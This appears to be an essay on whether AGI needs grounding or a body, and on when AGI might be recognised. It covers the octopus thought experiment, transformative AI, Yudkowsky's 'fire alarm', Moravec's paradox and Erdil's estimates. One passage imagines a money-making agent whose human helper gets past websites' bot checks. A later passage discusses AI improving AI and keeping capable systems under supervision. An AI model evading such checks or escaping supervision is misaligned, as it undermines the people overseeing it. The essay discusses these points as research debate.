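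Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A accepts this because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus cannot help. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

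The story contains an argument about meaning and a prediction about behaviour, which is that the octopus will eventually use language differently from someone who knows what the words refer to. The bear is no longer a good example, because so many people have written about bears that today's chatbots give sensible advice about them. The prediction could still hold for an emergency nobody has described, in a place the model cannot observe.

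Training methods have also changed since Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained only to predict strings of text. Many current models also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, but without a compiler or any examples of what a program does with its input. A model that practises by running its programs against tests gets this missing information. This gives it contact with something outside the text, though only with a computer and not with the wider physical world.

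The maps that researchers have recovered from language models narrow the disagreement but don't end it. The circle of months would look the same if every month moved round one place, so the circle alone doesn't show which point is June. Links to snow and school holidays would identify it for someone who already knew what snow was. But for a model trained only on text, "snow" is another symbol with its own neighbours, so the dictionary problem remains. The disagreement now depends on whether a large enough web of such relations can fit the world in only one way. If it can, text may be enough in principle; otherwise, the model needs some contact with the world to choose between the possible fits.

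In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, writes more about skill than about meaning. Other researchers had trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Some people took this as evidence that predicting symbols produces a model of the world. Spiegel objects that Othello is already a game of symbols. People can play it entirely with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. The network had also learned shortcuts that fail in some games, such as a rule that square B4 is empty if it does not come before A4 in the list of moves. He conjectures that language models also work by memorising a vast number of abstract rules about how symbols behave.

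Spiegel also doesn't think that adding pictures and robot movements to a language model will fix the problem. Engineers often train a separate part of the network on each kind of data and then join the parts, which he believes cuts the connections between seeing, speaking and moving. He would prefer a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. He is confident that joining separately trained parts will fail in the near term, but his arguments are mostly conceptual. His conclusion also follows partly from his definition of AGI, which requires the ability to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food.

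Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, often appears in this debate because of his work on *world models*, the parts of a system that predict how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, point out that this work makes little or no mention of embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, associate him with a middle position, on which agents could build their world models inside a simulation of physics. Neither description commits him to the view that AI needs a physical robot, since a system can need a world model without needing a body.

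### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan of the University of Southern California agree with Harnad that symbols need grounding, but they deny that grounding needs a body. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They chose these properties because they argue that an agent with all four would satisfy five established definitions of intelligence. They then check whether any of the properties requires a body.

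Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. Motivation requires an agent to rank some situations as better than others. Symbols alone don't provide that ranking, so it has to come from outside them, but it can come from human ratings of a chatbot's answers. Prediction doesn't even require grounding, since language models learn it from text. To understand causes, an agent has to act and then observe what changes, which it can do on a computer as well as in the physical world. Learning from experience requires a ranking of situations and a method of reaching better ones, and programs without bodies have learned chess and Go to a superhuman level by trial and error.

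Their example is a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Someone tells it to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare what each line of business earns, and expand the best one. A human helper transfers the money and gets past the checks websites use to block bots, but contributes no ideas.

The argument is weakest where it moves from intelligence to general intelligence at a human level. The four properties have no minimum standard. A chess program that learns by playing against itself has a goal, predicts positions, learns what its moves lead to and improves with experience, but it can only play chess. One of the five definitions does require an agent to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To meet it, Ma and Narayanan need to show that an agent without a body could have all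 four properties across that range, but they offer only narrow successes and an imagined agent. That agent's grounding is also uneven. It has direct experience of files and prices, but it knows coconuts only through other people's words and pictures, or through the helper who handles them on its behalf.

How far Ma and Narayanan really disagree with their opponents depends on what each of them means by a body.

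| Source | What counts as embodied | A simulated robot? | A program that acts on the web and keeps learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | A connection to the physical world through sensors and actuators | No | No |
| Fellous and colleagues | An autonomous system, real or simulated, whose body interacts with the physics of its world | Yes | Probably not |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Sensing and acting in a physical or virtual environment, in a way that mirrors human experience | Yes | Doubtful |
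| Paolo and colleagues | Anything that perceives, influences and learns from its environment | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and Narayanan | Presence in physical space | No | No |

Paolo and colleagues even count an intelligent network router as embodied, since it learns from the traffic it directs. By that standard, the money-making program has a body too, and much of their dispute with Ma and Narayanan is about how to define "embodied". Both papers hold that an intelligent agent must act on an environment and learn from the results.

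If the argument succeeds, it refutes Brooks and Pathak's claim that a machine needs a physical body to become generally intelligent. It does little to weaken the claim that language models lack something, since Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body in practice and deny only that intelligence requires physical intuition. The argument doesn't affect the claim about convincing people, because a machine could be intelligent without anyone believing it.

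Ma and Narayanan concede to the other side on timing. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is so hard to create. This concession is odd because the environment in their own example, the money-making program, is the internet, which already exists.

### A body as the way to convince people

Tan and Jaiswal, who work at Singapore's research agency A*STAR, also believe that AGI requires a body. Their more original argument is about what it would take for people to accept that AGI had arrived:

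1. No objective test of AGI is universally accepted, so recognition will depend on a consensus among leading figures in the field.
2. Superhuman skill at one intellectual task doesn't produce that consensus. A computer beat the world's best chess players in 1997, and nobody thought it could do anything else.
3. High scores on a broad range of formal tests don't produce it either. GPT-4 did well on law exams, and the general view in 2023 was still that AGI had not been achieved.
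4. Written tests of common sense would persuade some people, but a written question has already simplified the situation it describes.
5. The physical world is unpredictable, changes in real time and never repeats itself exactly, so a machine that acts in it has to deal with everything that the written question left out.
6. The most convincing demonstration would therefore be a machine that keeps learning and performing a broad range of tasks in the real world over an extended period.

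To decide whether you can eat a banana, you may need to notice that it is made of wax, that it belongs to someone else or that the meal hasn't started. Anyone who turns this into a written test question has to either mention the wax, which gives the answer away, or leave it out, which removes the difficulty.

Tan and Jaiswal predict that most "discerning" AI researchers will not be fully convinced until a robot has succeeded in "live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time". They offer no survey to support this. The word "discerning" also makes the prediction hard to refute, because any researcher convinced by a chatbot could be dismissed as undiscerning.

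The argument for this view is that chess, exams and written tests of common sense fall short, so performance in the physical world must be what counts. This elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and it omits, for example, hiring the program as a remote worker for a year. That test would also be live, uncontrolled and long, but would need no robot. Some of the argument's force may come from those conditions rather than from the need for a body.

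People also accept conversation as proof of intelligence in one another. Nobody doubts the intelligence of an almost completely paralysed person who writes a book by moving her eyes. Tan and Jaiswal could reply that good prose from a person is evidence of many other abilities because we already know what people are like, but a machine may write equally well and have none of those abilities. This is a good reply, but it applies to robots too. A robot that folds shirts perfectly may be unable to find the wardrobe, which nearly anyone who can fold a shirt can do.

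It is also easy to stage a demonstration that makes a robot look more capable than it is. The makers can choose the objects and the lighting, train the robot in the kitchen where they film, or have a person in another room operate the arms. They can also film several attempts and publish only the best. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

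Even an honest run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If a robot fails each chore with probability p, its chance of completing n chores in a row is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

provided that the chores are equally hard and one failure doesn't make another more likely. A robot that fails 26 per cent of the time will still complete ten in a row about once in every twenty tries. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, observers would need to see about 300 chores in a row without a failure.

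Tan and Jaiswal's conditions deal with most of this. Uncontrolled interactions prevent staging, and a long trial makes a lucky success unlikely. Newman's requirement of a house that neither the robot nor its developers have seen prevents rehearsal. But a robot with a hidden operator could pass a live, uncontrolled trial for months. Tan and Jaiswal define AGI as an autonomous machine, so someone would have to check for autonomy separately. If the robot carried its own computer, cutting its network connection would be enough. If it depended on a model in a data centre, cutting the connection would disable it even if it had no hidden operator, so inspectors would have to examine what was happening at the other end. Sceptics would then argue about whether a person was controlling the robot, as they now argue about whether exam questions leaked into the training data.

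Managing everyday physical life is also not enough to show human-level general intelligence. Tan and Jaiswal observe that billions of people get around, find food and shelter, and rest every day, and argue that this draws on the full range of human intelligence because anything might go wrong. An elephant does much the same for decades, in surroundings that nobody controls, but people don't credit it with human-level general intelligence. It cannot learn a new job from a description or explain afterwards why it failed. A convincing robot would have to do both, so it would need language.

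Harnad had already named such a test the "Total Turing Test". To pass it, a machine must match people both in conversation and in recognising and handling the things being discussed. The ordinary Turing test involves only exchanging symbols, which leaves open whether the machine's words connect to anything. Harnad argued that a machine that passed the total version would be grounded in the world, though he allowed that even this could not guarantee subjective meaning.

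The Total Turing Test requires both language and physical competence. If language comes first, sceptics who hold out for this test will not agree that general AI has arrived until machines also have physical competence. By then, machines may have been doing much of the world's office work for years.

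## The view that AI will change society before any milestone is agreed

Machines could take over much of the world's office work while sceptics are still waiting for a robot that passes the Total Turing Test. Several writers expect something like this, in which AI changes society before informed people agree that any machine is generally intelligent. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

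1. The effects of AI depend on which particular abilities it has and how people use them, not on whether anyone calls it general.
2. Those abilities arrive at different times.
3. Informed people, including sceptics, will not agree that a system is general until its last important weaknesses have gone.
4. So AI can have large effects before they agree.

This shows that large effects *can* come first, not that they will. Suppose AI acquires a valuable ability in year a, employers take d years to put it to wide use, and the last weakness that troubles sceptics disappears in year z. The effects come first only if

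a + d < z

Slow adoption makes d larger, which makes the view less likely to be true. Yet some of the view's best-known supporters expect adoption to take decades.

### Seven kinds of work out of ten

A hypothetical country has ten million workers, split evenly among ten kinds of jobs. An AI system does seven of these jobs better than most people: bookkeeping, programming, translation, customer service, legal drafting, graphic design and market research. It fails at nursing and repairing buildings, and it can't run a project for a year because it doesn't learn from its mistakes along the way.

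Employers in the seven fields need a quarter fewer people. Unless lower prices create enough new demand, 1.75 million people, or 17.5 per cent of the workforce, have to look for other work. Many of them will apply for the three million jobs that the system can't do. Nurses' pay may then stop rising even though no machine can do their work.

Whether this system is AGI depends on how one adds up its abilities. If the average worker scores 100 in each field, and the system scores 150 in each of the seven and 20 in each of the other three, the system averages 111 and beats people overall. But anyone who requires at least 100 in every field won't call it AGI. Leaving out nursing and repairs because they are physical doesn't change this, since the system also scores 20 at running a project, which is a cognitive task. Even though the sceptics would have a fair point about the project, the 1.75 million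 people would still need work.

### Defining AI by its effects

The term "transformative AI" was meant for cases like this one. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was giving the background to a decision by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy to make the risks of AI a major priority that year. For that decision, how many people AI would affect and how deeply mattered much more than how closely it resembled a human mind.

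Because this leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it fitted any of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
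- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

If the whole world were like the imaginary country, and the system could do the seven kinds of work unaided at a similar cost, the system would fit the second description despite its failures. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for this. AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking many other human abilities. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10 per cent, partly because there were many routes to it, some of which didn't require copying most of what a brain does.

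Karnofsky acknowledged that AI can meet one definition without meeting the other. The rough definition concerns how AI has changed the world, so people can apply it only afterwards, perhaps long afterwards. The detailed one mostly concerns what AI is able to do. If a system could do most jobs but the law kept it out of them, it would be transformative by the second bullet even though it had not changed the world.

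Meanwhile, other people were using "transformative" for much smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clear up the confusion by defining three levels of transformative change. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and extreme the change is.

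| Level | Kind of change | Historical example | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Affects most important aspects of life | Electricity | Practical control of machines through language |
| Radically transformative | Alters measures of human progress as much as the industrial revolution did | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

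Karnofsky's rough definition covers only the bottom row. The claim that AI will change society before people agree it is general is much easier to defend at the narrow level than at the radical one. At the narrow level it is hardly controversial, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI might be enough to reach that level. At the radical level, AI would have to do so much that people might well agree it was general by then.

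They give a reason to doubt even that. The work could be divided among many separate services, each able to do only a small part of it. A country might then automate most of its jobs without having any system that people would call general. The ten-jobs example would be even harder to score, because there would be seven systems, each scoring zero in nine of the ten fields.

### Smoke under the door

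Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would never be a time when people agreed that AGI was clearly approaching. He was responding to people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe and proposed to wait until then.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. When two of the three were actors pretending not to care, the real student reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, and sees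 that they look calm too.

A fire alarm solves this by creating *common knowledge*. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but people leave because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable. He predicts that for AGI "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable", and that nothing short of a running AGI will serve as an alarm.

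Some historical cases support him. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often experts make such mistakes, but they show that leading experts can fail to foresee what they will soon do themselves.

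He also describes a panel on which prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, though neither sounded sure. One named a physical task, putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a language task, scoring high on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.

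The essay supports the premise about disagreement much better than the conclusion about effects. Yudkowsky gave substantial weight to a future in which outsiders see hardly any sign of AGI until it appears, just as most people knew nothing of the atomic bomb until Hiroshima. In that future, AI doesn't transform society first. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay came closer to the argument about uneven abilities. The commenter imagined a fully human-like AI that needs three traits, A, B and C, and acquires them in that order. Researchers don't stop improving A when it reaches the human level, so A will probably be far beyond that level by the time C arrives. A longer wait for C therefore makes the unrecognised system more powerful.

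Yudkowsky listed the things that would finally convince leading scientists, including an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation". He treated this as equivalent to having AGI already. Another LessWrong reader later remarked that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, and asked whether it was therefore AGI. Many people who were impressed by ChatGPT did not conclude that it was. This supports Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs would remain debatable, but he was wrong to think that this ability would come only with AGI.

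Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that people rely on alarms less than he supposed, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, but the person surrounded by actors still stayed put. She thinks concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, widening discussion, and a few people who speak up early and accept the embarrassment. Most people stopped believing in a flat Earth, for example, without a "world-is-round alarm". She is agnostic about whether an alarm for AGI will come.

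If Grace is right, people could gradually come to agree on a milestone while some weaknesses remain, and no single event would mark the date. The third premise would then be too strict, though AI might still have large effects during the discussion.

### Why AGI might not be a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is any definite milestone to recognise. Their *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) responds to claims that OpenAI's model o3 was already a kind of AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was, and Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called it a "jagged" AGI, meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

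They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and because its use had immediate consequences, contributing to a quick end to the Second World War and changing the balance of power between states. They expect no such unmistakable event for AGI, because no particular level of ability has special significance. They also expect its effects to be slower, because businesses will need years to find uses for whatever the system can do.

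The other two versions also use nuclear weapons as an example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them to show that a technology can transform one domain without spreading through the economy, and Yudkowsky uses them to show how little warning outsiders may get. The three uses are compatible. The bomb was an unmistakable achievement once it had gone off, and most of the world had no idea that it was coming.

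To show why nobody will be able to say when AGI has arrived, Narayanan and Kapoor sort its definitions into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- Some definitions concern *effects*, such as OpenAI's condition that AI outperform people at most economically valuable work. But this depends on the world as well as the system. Society won't let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, so AI can't fully replace a medical researcher, however able it is.
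- Others concern what happens *inside* the system, such as whether it truly understands causes. Researchers can't easily observe this, and systems keep passing the behavioural tests that were supposed to stand in for it.
- The most common kind concerns *performance on tests*. Developers then build systems that do well on the tests without being equally useful elsewhere.

They conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only after seeing what it did. A company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

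This argument is persuasive about announcements, but less persuasive as a claim that the threshold doesn't matter, because a vague boundary can still separate very different things. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes able to live alone, but most twenty-year-olds can and no toddler can. The argument also applies better to AGI than to language or physical skill separately. Observers can see whether a robot can do the laundry in a stranger's house when it tries, even if nobody buys one for another twenty years.

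Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on slow adoption seems to undermine the claim that effects come first. If wide use takes thirty years and the last weaknesses disappear in ten, sceptics will be satisfied long before the economy has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies. They expect the weaknesses to last, and Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reports that they foresee many jobs in which people outperform the best AI for at least the next 50 years. They also believe that laboratory tests can't reproduce the complications of real work, so nobody will know whether AI can do most jobs until employers have tried it in most jobs. If so, z can't come much before the effects, because those trials are part of the same slow adoption.

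### Danger, or time to adapt

Yudkowsky thinks the lack of agreement is dangerous because people who wait for a sign that everyone accepts will start preparing too late or not at all. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing right away. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are more measured, but they warn that radical change might arrive without smaller changes to signal it, and that preparing for this would be quite different from preparing for gradual change.

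Narayanan and Kapoor are calmer because they expect AI's effects to come slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to write rules. As the cost of automated tasks falls, people move to tasks that machines don't yet do.

In the imaginary country, the number of layoffs depends on how quickly employers cut jobs. If careers last 40 years, about 175,000 of the seven million people in the affected fields retire each year. Employers could cut the 1.75 million jobs over ten years entirely through retirement, though they would hire no young people to replace the retirees. If they made the cuts in two years, at least 1.4 million people would lose their jobs. In both cases, the final number of jobs is the same and nobody has agreed that the system is AGI.

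Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Yudkowsky worries mainly about dangers of this kind, so figures on how slowly offices adopted electricity don't address his concern. Narayanan and Kapoor reply by separating *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, what people allow it to do. They argue that people can keep a very capable system under supervision, and they expect businesses to have good reasons to do so. They still want early-warning systems for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, in case they are wrong about it.

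The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, which would make estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Historical rates of adoption are less useful for settling this part of the disagreement than any other.

In the November 2025 article in Asterisk, the two camps agreed about much of the near future. Both thought AI might match experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would have failed if AI able to do virtually everything people do were developed and deployed within a decade. So although the camps disagree about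 almost everything after 2030, both expect AI's abilities to be very uneven, which is the premise this view most depends on.

### Could a demonstration still produce agreement?

The case against this view is that a striking enough demonstration might convince everyone at once, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. A LessWrong reader suggested two events that might do this for AI: talking robots in people's homes, which would make their owners uneasy, and an "AI Chernobyl", such as an AI-powered computer virus attacking a nuclear power station.

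An accident could persuade people that AI is dangerous without persuading them that it is general, because a narrow program can do terrible damage. A talking robot is a better candidate for an agreed milestone, since it would show both language and physical skill to people with no reason to exaggerate its abilities.

A machine with no remaining weaknesses would satisfy the third premise. To refute the view, a demonstration has to convince sceptics while weaknesses remain and before society has changed much. This is conceivable, since people don't demand perfection from one another. A professor who can't cook is still considered generally intelligent. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, similarly observes that a physicist doesn't need a Nobel prize to count as intelligent.

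The usual reply is to point to the *AI effect*, the cycle Newman described in which people discount an achievement once a machine manages it. Yudkowsky thinks they have good reason to, because people are poor judges of how much thought a task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mainly that chess requires less thought than they had assumed, and only a little about progress in AI.

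Suppose a hundred feats look equally hard, but twenty of them have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Programs with little general ability can manage only those twenty, so every feat they achieve would turn out to have had a shortcut, and sceptics would be right to dismiss each one.

They would be right as long as each success needed its own trick. If sceptics picked ten of the hundred feats at random and a single system managed them all, the chance that all ten had shortcuts would be about one in 94 million. The sceptics' best answer would be that one shortcut had worked for all ten, perhaps because the system had seen examples of each in training. Yudkowsky himself didn't dismiss every success. He took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, more seriously than Deep Blue because its methods were more general.

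So the AI effect is a good reply to any single feat, but a weaker one to a broad demonstration. It has been a good description of how people behave so far. *What Is an "AGI Fire Alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as abilities that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. It notes that machines have since managed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn of AGI, but *New Article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that there may be too little time between these achievements and AGI.

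People may also come to recognize AGI at different times. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, declared in January 2026 that AGI had arrived, and added, "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". A month later, Duraisamy claimed that a "jagged" version was here but that full AGI was still to come. Both made their claims without waiting for a particular feat, and neither could point to one that would convince the other.

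A household robot could meet the same resistance as the chess program. If it learned to do the laundry in any home after training on millions of hours of folding, few people would dispute its success, but some would conclude that laundry had never required much intelligence. Whether that conclusion would be reasonable depends on how hard perception and movement are.

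## Whether perception and action really are harder for machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Many people now use the name for the much broader claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, but Moravec was comparing only reasoning with perception and movement.

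*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found that perception and action were harder for machines than reasoning. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned already performed about as well as first-year university students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Moravec's university, Carnegie Mellon, had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess as well as the world's hundred best players if someone typed in the moves. A machine that could pick up and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

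Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. In arithmetic, for example, William Shanks published 707 digits of pi in 1873 after several years of calculating by hand, and a mistake had made the last 180 wrong. A computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989.

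Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection organised large parts of their brains to do both efficiently. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that people are bad at it by any absolute standard, but had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived. They also fail to notice how good they are at walking and seeing, because nearly everyone can do both.

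Moravec classed common sense, along with perception, as hard for machines. A medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no information about what bicycles or diseases were. A modern chatbot wouldn't make this mistake, and it learned the difference mostly from text. So machines gained at least one of the abilities that Moravec grouped with seeing and walking by learning language instead.

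### Waiting for faster computers

Moravec didn't expect robots to stay clumsy. He thought their computers were too slow, and Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much faster they needed to be. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

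1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, the whole brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

By his account, AI researchers had worked with far less computing power than this. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets kept most AI programs at around a million instructions per second throughout. Poor results in robot vision therefore did not prove that computers could never solve the problem. He expected a machine with the computing power of a brain to cost about $1,000 before 2030.

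Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed grew from 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in the 1970s to 10<sup>13</sup> in the mid-1980s and 10<sup>14</sup> a decade later, by his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, thought speed was the wrong thing to worry about. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that even a billion times more processing power would guarantee human-level intelligence or vision without better ideas.

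Moravec gave dates, so we can check who was right. In 1991 he forecast that robots with a billion operations per second would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and that some would clean bathrooms, tune cars and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would vacuum, dust and take out the garbage by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived on time, but the robot cook didn't, even though computers became fast enough. McCarthy was therefore closer to the truth about household chores.

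Despite the paradox named after him, Moravec also expected robots that could do chores to come before machines that could reason about everyday life. He expected the reasoning machines in 2030–2040. Reasoning programs needed small amounts of clean information, such as the fact that a knife is on the counter, and he thought a robot's internal simulation of the kitchen would have to supply it.

### A lifetime of training

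Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, rebuilt the evolutionary argument with modern AI in mind. Ege Erdil was then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. He treats the brain as a neural network that learns during a person's life, and begins by estimating how much computing that learning takes. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and each firing does roughly the work of one multiplication and one addition. By the age of 30, a person has lived for about a billion seconds:

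10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations

His lowest estimate of the brain's speed matches the figure Moravec derived from the retina. Erdil notes that a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, has about as much raw processing power as a brain.

Erdil next asks where the brain's knowledge comes from. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each letter is one of four and so takes two bits, which makes the genome about 750 megabytes, not the roughly 400 that Erdil gives. Even with the larger figure, the brain would hold about 130,000 times as much information as the genome, or over 16,000 times as much if each synapse stored only one bit.

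The genome is therefore too small to specify the strength of each connection. Erdil concludes that evolution produced the network and its method of learning, but that each person has to learn most of the content. Moravec noted the same mismatch in 1998, contrasting the brain's 100 billion neurons with "only a few billion bits of genome". Some skill could still be inherited, because a short set of instructions can produce a lot of orderly wiring. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by practice. Erdil allows for basic instincts of this kind.

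Erdil estimates that the best AI systems already use at least as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. They aren't, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks. Its methods aren't better for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

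Erdil expects the brain's methods to be best for skills that meet two conditions. The skill must be old, since natural selection works slowly, and doing it better must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too new. Basic communication is old, but Erdil argues that selection for it was weak for most of that time, because communicating well helps little when nobody else can.

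His rule is therefore that machines will take longest to master the skills for which evolution has given people very good learning methods, unless engineers can make up for worse methods with much more data. Erdil (2025) puts it the other way round in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, saying that AI should reach human level first where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in method. Language does well on both counts, since it is fairly new in evolutionary terms and people have written so much of it down.

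### Backflips and glasses of water

Nobody can measure directly how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ. Long selection leaves everyone with nearly the same ability. Some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others, but people's metabolisms don't differ that much in efficiency. Erdil believes that controlling our muscles is harder than talking, and talking harder than chess. People rank them the other way because they judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. If Erdil is right, the larger the gap between the typical person and the best, given equal training, the earlier machines should take over the task.

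Speakers at a conference warned against being dazzled by robots that can do backflips, because many of the same robots struggle with stairs or a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). Variation in human ability explains this difference better, since very few people can do a backflip and almost everyone can pick up a glass. Evolutionary age doesn't explain it, because a backflip uses the same old muscles and sense of balance as climbing stairs.

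But nearly every adult also plays noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers mastered it long ago. The game is too easy to reveal any variation in skill. Conversely, surgeons surely differ in skill, which points to early automation, yet Erdil expects surgery to be automated late because it requires dexterity. He admits that the signal doesn't always work and recommends it as one among many. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which applies Moravec's paradox to the American labour market, also combines variation in performance with other factors, including how much data exists and how much of a task people can do but not explain.

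### Erdil's order since December 2024

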